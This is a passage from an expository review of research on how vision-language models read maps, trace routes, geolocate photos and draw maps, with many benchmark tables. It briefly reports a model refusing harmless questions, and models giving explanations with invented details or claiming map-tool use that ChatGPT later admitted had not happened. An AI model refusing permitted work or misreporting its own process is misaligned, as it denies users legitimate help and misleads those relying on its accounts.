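The plots in this experiment are deliberately awkward. To see how often the same thing happens on ordinary maps, Kawakatsu and colleagues drew 400 maps of random parts of Japan and let standard plotting software place the labels. They then picked random points on the maps. For 78% of the points inside a labelled contour line, the nearest label belonged to a different line.

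This figure probably overstates how common the problem is. Only 5.6% of the points had the arrangement used in the experiment, where the nearest label is on the next labelled line outwards. The researchers also tested models on 120 naturally occurring points where the nearest label was misleading. Only one of the ten open models did significantly worse on them than on other points. All ten scored between 25% and 62% on these maps, so they may have been too weak at the task for a difference to show.

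In a test relevant to hikers, the researchers drew a trail on real terrain. Moving one label to a misleading position made seven of the ten open models significantly worse at judging whether the trail crossed a given contour line.

### Consistency on easy pictures

Each model answered each contour question only once, so the scores don't show whether it would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on 544 questions that people find easy. Many of the questions require skills similar to those used in reading maps, such as counting objects, reading text in pictures and telling what an arrow points to, although the exam is not a test of maps.

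The questions come in groups of four close variants. The table compares how often a model was right on a single try with how often it got a whole group right in 16 tries, four for each variant.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If mistakes were spread randomly across questions, a model that was right 96.1% of the time would get all 16 tries right on about 53% of questions. GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 79%, so its mistakes must be concentrated on certain questions. Claude Opus 5.5 lost about four points because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

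A good result on this test does not guarantee good label binding. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on it than Claude Fable 5.2 but worse on the conflicting contour plots.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The largest category was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, at 31%, followed by miscounting, at 23%. A language model assigned these causes, and a second model attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The share partly depends on the test, in which 58% of the questions include an image. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on everyday pictures.

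### Vision, spatial reasoning or both

A model may answer a question about a map incorrectly because it failed to see what is on the map or because it failed to reason about it. Giving the model the same layout as text helps separate the two causes. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) found that most vision-language models did worse with a picture of a simple map or grid than comparable language models did with a description of it.

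In *Mind the Spatial Gap*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and real data from six cities. Their 4,200 questions cover relations such as touching, direction, distance and order. Each model received the roads, buildings and other features either as lists of coordinates or as a labelled map drawn from the same data.

| Model | Open questions, coordinates | Open questions, map | Multiple choice, coordinates | Multiple choice, map |
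|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.4% | 60.6% | 96.6% | 73.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.5% | 51.4% | 91.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52.5% | 38.4% | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 37.2% | 34.9% | 46.7% | 40.9% |

GPT-6 Astra made almost no avoidable mistakes with coordinates. The coordinate lists for 150 questions left out a detail needed for the answer, so 96.4% is about the highest score a model could reach without guessing. Its errors on the map must therefore come mostly from reading the image. The open questions exaggerate the gap between coordinates and map, because answers had to be within one metre or one degree, and nobody could measure a map that precisely by eye. But the gap was still more than 23 points on the multiple-choice questions, which do not require such precision.

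Qwen3-VL 8B did poorly in both formats, so for small models, reading the image is only part of the problem. Across all nine models, questions about distances and other measurements were the hardest, even with coordinates. On Rodríguez Salgado's mazes, Claude Opus 4.7 also did far better with text than with images.

Results on contour plots also suggest that some errors occur before the reasoning begins. On weather charts, Kawakatsu and colleagues asked the open models which of the two printed numbers belonged to the innermost line, which required no further reasoning. Gemma 4 31B was right 91% of the time on the control version and 48% on the conflict version. In a separate test on terrain maps, they added a sentence giving the heights of the two lines around A, so the model only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy rose in all ten open models, for example from 61% to 99% for Qwen3.8 27B.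 Giving the numbers without saying which line each belonged to did not reliably help.

The researchers also fitted linear probes to the activations of three open models. After a model had processed the image but no text, a probe could recover the correct answer to the conflict questions at most 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. So these models may never have had the right match in an easily usable form. In two of the three, the wrong answer became easier to decode as the model wrote the sentence linking the nearer number to A. Some of the error may therefore arise during the reasoning, although this analysis shows only when the wrong answer appears, not its cause.

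If perception is the main obstacle, more reasoning should help models less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's share of perfect groups from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Pyo and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ovis2.5, a small model, answered 60 of their map questions correctly only when it reasoned first. Nearly half of these were about compass directions on maps with north at the top, and only 5% involved matching a symbol to the legend.

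Map images still help models in some cases. *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026) tested 22 models on choropleth maps, which shade each region according to a value such as income. Twenty of them did best when given both the data and the map. But Ren and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding a map to the coordinates, possibly because their coordinates already contain everything on the map, whereas a table of values may leave out which regions are next to each other.

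### Whether map reading bears on the claim about text

All the models that failed these tests had learned from images as well as text, so their errors aren't evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. The contour plots also show invented landscapes, so knowledge of real places wouldn't help a model read them.

Fei-Fei Li was right that models that can process images have trouble with spatial tasks that people find easy, but her remark that the best of them rarely beat chance on distance, orientation and size may no longer hold. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 73% of the multiple-choice questions about city maps, where guessing would give 25%, though those questions also cover easier relations such as touching.

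Her explanation, that models turn their input into sequences of tokens, fits the results less well. A list of coordinates also becomes a sequence of tokens, yet GPT-6 Astra answered questions about distance, direction and order far better from such lists than from maps. So the sequence format alone doesn't prevent a model from reasoning about space. How a model converts a picture into tokens may still matter, but none of these tests compared different ways of doing that.

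## Whether models can compare routes and distances on a map image

A street map shows a network of roads. Drivers can travel only along the roads and turn only where roads meet, so two places can be close together on the page but far apart by road, for example on opposite banks of a river with one bridge. Drivers care about the distance along the roads, called the network distance, and someone who has only the picture must trace the roads to find it. A metro map shows a network of stations and the lines between them. Its designers usually space the stations to make the map easy to read, so distance on the page is an even poorer guide to network distance.

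### Three possible sites for a depot

Suppose a delivery company wants to put a depot where the total driving distance to three customers is lowest. The customers are on a straight street, at 0, 200 and 400 metres from its western end. A railway runs along the north side of the street, and the only road across it is at the 500-metre mark. The company is considering three sites:

- P1 is 100 metres north of the middle customer, on a parallel road beyond the railway.
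- P2 is 200 metres south of the street, on a side road that joins it at the 300-metre mark.
- P3 is on the street itself, at the 600-metre mark.

| Site | Total in a straight line | By road to each customer | Total by road |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 547 m | 900, 700 and 500 m | 2,100 m |
| P2 | 808 m | 500, 300 and 300 m | 1,100 m |
| P3 | 1,200 m | 600, 400 and 200 m | 1,200 m |

P1 looks best on the map but is by far the worst, because every van has to drive east to the crossing and then back. The best site is the one that minimises the sum of the road distances:

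$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{i} d(p, D_i)$$

Here $d(p, D_i)$ is the distance by road from site $p$ to customer $i$. A model can rule out P1 just by noticing the railway, but it has to measure distances fairly accurately to choose between P2 and P3, because their totals differ by only 100 metres.

### Street maps of ten US downtowns

*MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on questions of this kind, along with 11 other tasks. Its maps show ten US downtowns, drawn from OpenStreetMap data, with labelled markers such as a green dot for the start of a route and blue dots for possible sites. Each of the 6,000 questions has two versions of the map, one about 1 km across and a closer one about 350 metres across. Both show all the markers the question needs.

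Each map has an underlying road network that the models never saw. A model answered by naming markers, such as one site or an ordered list of points along a route. A program then located those markers in the network and checked the answer against an exact solution it had computed. This is stricter than comparing the wording of two sets of directions, because the program can detect a route that goes the wrong way down a one-way street.

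The table gives the main score for each task, averaged over the two versions of the map.

| Task | Range of the seven models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two places with the same name apart | 79–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Obey one-way streets | 78–98% | 94% | 98% |
| Pass through a required stop | 70–98% | 98% | 98% |
| List the sites within a given road distance | 65–77% | 76% | 77% |
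| Find the cheapest accessible car park within range | 47–75% | 75% | 75% |
| Find the loading dock and the nearest car park | 38–70% | 62% | 70% |
| Avoid a closed road and a hazard zone | 37–63% | 59% | 50% |
| Avoid stairs | 30–74% | 70% | 74% |
| Find a way around a closed road | 35–63% | 57% | 56% |
| Choose the depot that reaches the most customers | 19–47% | 45% | 47% |
| Pass one type of place on the way to another | 8–71% | 51% | 71% |
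| Choose the site with the least total road distance | 17–21% | 17% | 20% |

In the first task, the map shows two places with the same name, and the model has to pick the one in a given position, such as east of a striped zone. Guessing would be right half the time, but five of the seven models made almost no mistakes. These five could evidently find labels and tell which side of something a place was on.

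The high scores for simple routes are less informative because they measure whether a route is legal, not whether it is short. The scoring program also fills in the roads between named markers, so a model could apparently pass by listing only the start, the required stop and the destination. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 98% on routes with a required stop and 96% on one-way streets, but only 35% when it had to route around a closed road. As with Vafa and colleagues' taxi routes, a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model knows the layout.

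### Removing questions that the nearest site would answer

In the depot problem from the example, the model has to find the site with the least total road distance, and no model got more than 21% of these questions right. Venkatanarayanan and Isaac call this near chance. They don't say how many sites each question offered, but with five, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

They also removed every question in which the site nearest in a straight line was the right answer, so that a model could not succeed by judging closeness on the page. A model that always chose the nearest site in a straight line would score zero, even if the same rule worked well on most ordinary maps.

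The models scored well above zero, so they can't have chosen the nearest site every time. They may have been guessing, or they may have followed proximity on some questions and something else on others. The paper does not report how often they chose the nearest site, which would help distinguish these explanations. The prompt warned the models that the nearest site is often not the best. A model that responded by ruling out the nearest of the five sites and guessing among the other four would score 25%, higher than any of the seven models did.

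The result shows that the models could not reliably compare road distances on these maps, because a model that could measure accurately along the roads would have got nearly every question right, even when the nearest site was the wrong choice. It doesn't show how often a model would choose badly on an ordinary map, where the nearest site may well be the best one. Kawakatsu and colleagues included such cases for comparison in their contour plots, but MapReason-OSM has none among its questions about sites.

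Some of the questions may also be hard for people, but there is no human score for comparison. The best site had to beat the second best by at least 5%. If three customers are each about 200 metres away by road, 5% of the total is 30 metres, or an average of 10 metres per route. Ten metres is about 10 pixels on the wider map and 29 on the closer one. The researchers also merged junctions within about 10 metres of each other before computing the answers, so the correct answer may depend partly on this simplification when the top two sites are nearly tied.

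The models did better when the differences were larger. In the loading-dock task, the nearest car park by road was always at least 12% closer than the next, and GPT-5.5 got 70% right even though it also had to identify the correct entrance. The task may also have been easier because it required comparing single distances rather than sums of distances.

Venkatanarayanan and Isaac conclude that the models have difficulty working with road distances rather than perceiving the map. Their evidence is limited because they tested the models only with images, so a model that could add up road lengths but misjudged them in the image would also fail.

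### Answers that change with zoom

Average agreement between each model's answers on the two versions of the same map ranged from 59% for GPT-4o mini to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with GPT-5.5 at 72%. Both versions show the same markers, so a model that had worked out the road layout should usually give the same answer on both.

For routes, however, agreement means the share of road that two answers have in common. Two different routes can both be legal, so low agreement does not always mean one of them is wrong. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary variation between runs. To measure that, the researchers would have had to ask the same question about the same version of the map more than once.

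### Routes on metro maps

Passengers don't need to measure small distances on a metro map, because they mainly need to know which stations are on which line and where the lines meet. *ReasonMap* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on transit maps of 30 cities. Each question asks for a route between two stations, and an answer is correct if its lines and changes would get a passenger there, even indirectly. Harder questions count for more toward the score.

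OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 63% on questions about only the lines and changes and 59% on questions that also covered the stations in between. Common errors included confusing lines that have similar colours or run side by side. There is no human baseline, and scores for 2026 models do not appear to have been published.

Feng and colleagues also gave some models the same questions without the map, and with the lines and stations written out as text. These are the scores on the shorter questions:

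| Model | Map image | No map | Network as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 43% | 22% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | – | 82% |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 34% | 14% | 81% |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | 13% | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9% | 9% | 23% |

The strongest models tested could plan a route when given the network as text, so most of their errors came from reading the map. This is evidence against a general claim that models can read maps but can't reason about networks. But these questions require only a workable route, which is easier to find than the shortest one. The scores without a map show that the models also remembered parts of some networks. The two smallest models gained almost nothing from seeing the map.

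### The shortest route and the best route

*MapTab* (Shang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test on metro maps of 160 cities and visitor maps of 168 tourist attractions. A model must name every stop on a best route in the right order, and one omission makes the whole answer wrong. In an example from *RLHarness* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model got a Hong Kong metro route from Chai Wan to Tai Koo wrong because it left out Heng Fa Chuen.

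In half of the conditions below, the models received only the map. In the other half, they also received a table of invented travel times, prices and ratings for comfort and reliability, and had to find the best route by some or all of these measures.

| | Metro, map only | Metro, map and table | Tourist, map only | Tourist, map and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.1% | 62.2% | 91.7% | 72.8% |
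| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.2% | 60.5% | 68.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 43.6% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 12.1% |

The human participants were the paper's authors, who had scratch paper and calculators, so other people might do worse. The two leading models answered without extended reasoning, so their scores may understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do. They still did far better than GPT-4o, and on metro maps with a table, GPT-5.5 Instant did better than the human participants.

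The table made the metro task harder for people but easier for these models. Shang and colleagues suggest this is probably because the table lists the station names, which helps a model read a crowded map. On the simpler tourist maps, the models needed less help reading, and the extra criteria lowered their scores.

A model that scores well with the table may not have weighed the times and prices. Shang and colleagues examined this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. On metro maps, it was right 26% of the time when the best route was also the shortest, but only 3% of the time when a longer route was best. On tourist maps, the figures were 40% and 11%. Judging from the overall scores, the shortest route was also the best in roughly three-quarters of the metro questions, so a model could do well by choosing the shortest route and ignoring the criteria.

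This analysis provides a comparison that MapReason-OSM lacks, because it includes questions on which the simple rule works and others on which it fails. The rule here is to take the shortest route instead of the nearest site. The analysis covers only one small model, which also never gave the correct total travel time for a metro route. Models often left out the time spent at stations or changing trains, and any omission makes the total wrong.

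Qwen3-VL-8B makes mistakes on metro maps both in reading the map and in planning the route. When Shang and colleagues classified its errors, 38% involved misreading how the stations connect, 36% involved the search for a route, and 21% were errors of perception, such as misread station names. An answer could have more than one kind of error.

### Routes on tourist maps

*Can Large Vision Language Models Read Maps Like a Human?* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MapBench, an earlier test with 1,649 questions about 100 maps of zoos, museums, campuses and similar places. The score is the length of the model's route divided by the length of the shortest one, so 1 is perfect.

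When GPT-4o answered directly, its routes averaged between 1.4 times the necessary length on theme park maps and 2.8 times on hiking trail maps. Step-by-step prompts helped on some kinds of map and hurt on others, partly because the models described landmarks far from the route.

These averages may be too favourable because they leave out cases where a model gave no usable route, which happened often with the open models. Xing and colleagues also kept only questions to which GPT-4o had given a valid response. They tested only models from 2024 and report no human score, so MapBench is mainly useful as a record of models' early performance.

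### Following a line across the page

All these tasks require a model to stay on the right road or line. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tests this skill without place names or a choice of routes. Each picture shows a single line that bends at coloured markers, and the model must list the markers in order from a given starting point.

| Model | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|
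| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automatic reasoning | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% |

The models had the most trouble where the line crossed itself. Accuracy was fairly steady up to the first crossing and then fell sharply, which suggests that models often took the wrong branch. Nearby lines that were not part of the path reduced accuracy less, but their effect grew as a model passed more of them. Metro maps have both crossings and nearby lines, and a reader who takes the wrong branch at a crossing ends up on a different line.

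More reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini used more than twice as many reasoning tokens on the automatic setting but did slightly worse. On 480 of the hardest pictures, GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons for longer, got 57.5% right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro's failures were mostly failures to finish. It returned an answer for only 60% of the pictures, but 95% of those answers were correct.

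Models can lose track of a line even when no lines cross. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked models to follow spirals wound to different tightness. People's accuracy was 100% on the loosest spirals and 98.6% on the tightest. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 96.0% to 48.3%. As the spirals tightened, most of the models jumped to the neighbouring turn more often. Doubling the resolution did not substantially improve their accuracy.

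Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points, but most other models gained little. On these spirals, GPT-5.4 tended to reconstruct the shape as a set of rings instead of following the line from dot to dot. That can work on a regular spiral, but streets and metro lines seldom have such a simple shape. On metro maps, Hong and colleagues found that models still switched to nearby lines, and that they reasoned by narrowing down a list of station names instead of tracing the line.

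To look for the source of the problem, the researchers also fitted linear probes to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the dot it had reached on a line. The probes could always identify that dot's colour. When two other lines ran nearby, the probes' best accuracy for the next dot's colour fell from 57% to 37% in the part of the model that processes the image, and the model's own accuracy at tracing the line fell from 100% to 28%. In this small model, at least, information about where the line goes next was already weaker before the language model began to reason about it.

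## What locating photographs and drawing maps show

Vision-language models that lose track of a line on a metro map can often work out where someone took a holiday photo. Chatbots have also produced maps of the United States with states called "Onegon" and "Gelahbrin". Neither locating photos nor drawing maps directly tests whether models know how the world is laid out, although the first result suggests that they do and the second suggests that they don't.

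### Anthropic's claim about photographs

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to say where 6,000 Flickr photos were taken, without web search, other tools or the location data that cameras attach to photo files. Anthropic first removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups.

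Anthropic had no human scores for these photos, so it used results for GeoGuessr players that Haas and colleagues published in 2024. GeoGuessr is an online game in which people see a Google Street View scene and guess where it is. Its Champion Division is the top 0.01% of players.

| Models and players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
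| GeoGuessr, Champion Division | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr, Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr, Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

On this basis, Anthropic wrote that the best models are "now approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The comparison is rough because players and models saw different pictures. Players could look around and move along the road, while the models had a single image. But people tend to photograph sights, while Street View cars also record a lot of ordinary road, so the players' scenes may have been harder.

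The Flickr photos had also been public for years, so the models might have learned some of them together with their locations. Anthropic checked this with photos from after the models' training data ended and found a similar pattern of results.

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed far more photos within a kilometre of their true locations. Finding the right region and the exact spot therefore seem to be somewhat separate abilities.

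### Bellingcat's test

Bellingcat, a group that verifies photos and videos using public sources, tested the claim a month later. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one pair of coordinates per photo. They chose harder photos than in their two 2025 tests.

They scored the answers in two ways. One was GeoGuessr's own scoring system, which Haas and colleagues had worked out from the game. It is approximately

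$$S = 5000\,e^{-d/1490}$$

where $d$ is the error in kilometres. An answer 200 km off earns about 4,370 points and one 2,000 km off about 1,310, so the score shows whether a model found the general area. But an error of 500 metres earns 4,998 points and an error of 5 km earns 4,983, which hides a difference that matters a great deal to an investigator. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, on which an improvement from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km.

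Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at locating the 52 photos. The leading models placed more than half of them within 25 km, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. GeoSeer, a commercial location service, refused to locate four photos, Mistral Large 4 refused one, and Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for another because it repeatedly ran out of time.

Postma and Ramalho found big improvements since 2025, but concluded that investigations still need people because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, since even Mythos Preview was more than a kilometre off on about three-quarters of the Flickr photos. That accuracy can be enough to beat a GeoGuessr champion, but it is of limited use to someone who has to identify the building in a picture.

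*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), describes a smaller test of the same claim, using ten photos that colleagues had taken in ten countries. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km, compared with 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. ChatGPT could search the web, unlike the models in Anthropic's test. These figures are only a rough indication because the test used ten photos, with one attempt at each.

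### Recognising a place and matching it to a map

People usually start locating a photo by recognising things in it. The language on a sign, the shape of a roof or the kind of tree may indicate the country, and the name of a shop may indicate the town. To find the exact spot, they may then have to compare the scene with a map, for example by finding a road that bends towards a ridge at the same angle as in the photo.

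For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, to write down how they located 500 Street View scenes. The experts most often cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture. One clue was that short bollards with a black cap and a vertical reflector are found in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. Some clues, such as the quality of the Street View camera, were unrelated to the place itself.

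In one example, an expert was certain that a scene was in Argentina and thought it was probably in the Córdoba mountains. The expert then used the angles of the ridge and the road to suggest Provincial Route 1 in San Luis. Only this last step required matching the scene to a map. Someone who had learned which bollards, plants and buildings belong to which country could have named Argentina without knowing where it is.

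Talreja and colleagues also asked models to locate the scenes and explain their answers, and scored each explanation by how well it agreed with an expert's.

| | Correct country | Agreement with an expert, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90–97% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64% | 22 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 58% | 24 |
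| A language model told the location but not shown the picture | – | 18 |

The best models were nearly as good as the experts at naming the country, but their explanations were worse. They tended to state the answer first and then justify it, sometimes with details not in the photo. The two small models' explanations scored little better than those of a model that had never seen the photo. A model's list of clues is therefore weak evidence of how it identified the place.

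Models' accounts of using a map are no more reliable. 澎湃新闻 found that models mentioned map tools when describing their work, but ChatGPT later wrote that it had not really used Google Earth to match the terrain.

Models with web access often locate photos by searching for text. Columbia Journalism Review reports that most of the models it tested seemed to describe a photo in words and then search for that description, whereas a reverse image search compares colours, shapes and textures. In the Chinese test, ChatGPT noticed a pier in a photo from southern Chile and found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses at Bahía Porvenir. This was skilled research, but it didn't require knowing where the bay is.

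Models can also make mistakes by relying too heavily on a conspicuous clue. Anthropic gives the example of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, and Opus 5 chose Melbourne, Australia. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a photo from Bellingcat's 2025 tests that showed a Ferris wheel behind the beach at Noordwijk. Most of the older models correctly named the Netherlands but failed to find the town, and many relied on the Ferris wheel and named a different seaside resort.

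None of these tests measures how much of a model's success comes from recognising a place rather than matching the scene to a map. Recognition could account for much of it. A model that recognises Cape Town and remembers the city's coordinates will often guess within 25 km, and one that recognises a famous building may guess within a few metres. Both are geographic recall, the least demanding of the four tests of understanding a map. Finding the exact spot shown in a photo of an unremarkable place would be stronger evidence that a model can match a scene to a map, because it would have to work out which of many similar roads or bays fits the scene.

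### Location information inside vision models

In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) looked for location information in the activations that photos produce. They fitted the same kind of linear probe that Gurnee and Tegmark had used on place names. Their photos came from Flickr and a landmark collection. They took at most five photos per area from each source so that Europe and North America would not dominate.

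The average R² was above 0.4 for larger models trained on both pictures and text, and mostly below 0.3 for models trained on pictures alone. The larger models trained on both reached about 0.8 on landmarks and street scenes. The probes recovered little location information from close-ups of objects and food. They found usable location information in photos of signs and text only for the models trained with text, which is consistent with the idea that reading matters.

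MetaCLIP, which learned from images with captions and has about 600 million parameters, did better than a picture-only model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same dataset, so size does not explain the difference. This result counts against the view that language is the main obstacle to spatial knowledge. But captions often name the place in a photo, so the text may have helped mainly by attaching names to scenes.

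When Locatelli and colleagues added a prompt asking for the photo's latitude and longitude, the probe's R² for a Qwen model rose as high as 0.88 on landmarks. Without the prompt, location information faded in the later layers of some models, and for Gemma the probe became less accurate than guessing the average position.

As with place names, a high R² does not prove that a model has an overall layout or uses one when it names a location.

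### Misspelt states and misplaced countries

Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025) quotes a test in which the technology site *The Register* asked OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) for a map of the USA with each state named. The states had the right shapes and sizes, but only Montana and Kansas had the right names. Oregon was labeled "Onegon", Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia". When the Language Log writer repeated the request, more names were correct, but Florida was labeled "FEORDA" and North Dakota "MOROTA".

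GPT-5's mistakes in drawing maps are poor evidence about its knowledge of geography. It gave a perfect list when asked in text for the states, their capitals and their areas. It also made mistakes in pictures other than maps. Its timeline of US presidents included "Willian H. Brusen", and Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) reports similar errors in a drawing of a possum with five body parts labelled.

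The system that drew the map reproduced the outlines but garbled the names. Browning and LeCun's argument implies the opposite, that a system that learned from language should be better at names than at outlines.

Other maps put things in the wrong place as well as misspelling names. Brilliant Maps' *23 Examples Of AI Being Dumb When It Comes To Making Maps* (2025) includes a walking map of London with three Tower Bridges, only one of them next to the Thames, and with St Paul's Cathedral on the wrong side of the river. In July 2026, the US State Department showed an AIDS conference a map of Africa with every country mislabelled, according to CNA's *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026). The image carried a watermark indicating that it was made with OpenAI's tools.

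The following month, a middle school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its students a planner with a map on which Kentucky was "Venecky" and Illinois was "Vitoiis". The planner also had a nonsensical periodic table and an extra planet called "Marc". In *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use*, an article for the news site Gizmodo, Novak (2026) tried to reproduce the map. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude produced accurate maps of the United States. Gemini, which uses the image generator Nano Banana, produced gibberish, including a state called "Nontana".

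Novak could not find out which tool the school had used. It may have been Gemini, an older image generator or an obscure product for schools. He does not report repeating the requests, and GPT-5's two maps show how much the result can vary between attempts. So his experiment shows that accurate maps were possible in August 2026 and that bad ones still occurred, but not how often.

### Painting a map and plotting one

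Many image generators start with random noise and change it in steps until it resembles pictures that fit the prompt. Such a system can learn from the maps in its training data that each state has a certain outline with some lettering inside. But it draws the letters as shapes, just as it draws the borders, and doesn't have to look up any names. One of Language Log's readers suggested that GPT-5's map went wrong because the generator imitated the look of map lettering without treating it as language.

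A language model can instead write a program that plots a map from a file of boundary data. The program would work roughly like this:

1. Load the file, in which each record holds a state's name and the latitudes and longitudes of points along its border.
2. Use a map projection to convert each point into a position on the page.
3. Join the points to draw the border.
4. Print the name from the same record inside that border.

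The label for Kentucky can read "Venecky" here only if the file contains that mistake. Claude presumably drew Novak's map with code, though Novak does not say whether it used boundary data.

An accurate map made this way is weak evidence of geographic knowledge, because the file supplies the names, shapes and positions. The language model only has to write the program. If it had to write the border coordinates from memory, the map would show more about its knowledge of the layout.

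Programs can produce bad maps too. *The Illusion of AI Mapping Intelligence*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, warns that models invent datasets and functions. It adds that a program may run without errors even though nobody has checked the projection or the elevation units. The resulting map can look plausible but be wrong, which may be harder to notice than an error like "Venecky".

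*Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (2026) describes a system by Wei and colleagues that combines boundary data with an image generator, so users can choose a visual style and still get an accurate map.

### Evidence from drawings

In *ChatGPT Blows Mapmaking 101*, Marcus uses a map to question whether ChatGPT is smart. He asked it to show the states with major ports and above-average incomes, and it highlighted Illinois, which was not in the table it had just given him. This mismatch is fair evidence that the product is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the language model knew where Illinois is or which states belonged on the map.

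GPT-5's perfect list of states shows that the model knew the names it garbled on its map. But the list gives only names and areas, so it doesn't show whether the model knew which states border each other.

No systematic test of map drawing by the models of 2026 appears to have been published, so the evidence is mostly anecdotes, and people are more likely to share a ridiculous map than a correct one. The closest test, *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026), compared real photos of 112 street blocks in 25 cities with pictures of them from six open image generators. Adding the street and neighbourhood names to the prompt made the pictures more like the right place, while adding GPS coordinates helped only slightly and unevenly. When Tan substituted the names of other blocks in the same city, the pictures became harder to match to the correct block. The generators had evidently learned what certain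 named places look like, but they made little use of coordinates.

A fair test of a language model's knowledge would keep the image generator out of the process, as henry's land-or-water maps do.

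## Whether training, tools or a different input removes the weakness

Researchers have tried to improve how language models handle maps by training them on more examples, giving them geometry in a different form, and connecting them to mapping software. Each remedy also tests an explanation for the weakness. If more examples fix it, the fault was in the training data. If software fixes it, the model lacked the facts or couldn't do the calculation. If only a new form of input works, the problem was the way text or pictures represent space. These inferences are loose because a remedy can compensate for a fault without correcting it, just as a calculator helps both people who never learned long division and people who make careless mistakes.

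### Training on generated maps

Google's MapTrace project tests whether models trace routes badly because they have seen too few examples. Panagopoulou and Goyal (2026), in *Teaching AI to read a map*, argue that models see many pictures of paths but little that teaches them that paths connect and that people can't walk through walls. Tracing enough routes by hand would take too long, and many good maps of malls and theme parks are proprietary. So Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues (2025), in *MapTrace*, generated both the maps and the routes:

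1. A language model writes a short description of a map, for example of a zoo, and an image generator draws it.
2. A program groups the map's pixels by colour. Each group is a candidate path mask, a black-and-white image of where people can walk. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the masks with the map and rejects the bad ones.
3. The program divides the mask into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and links nearby blocks, which turns the picture into a network.
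4. It picks a start and an end at least 200 pixels apart and finds the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for networks.
5. It reduces the route to a short list of pixel coordinates, and Gemini checks that the line stays on the paths.

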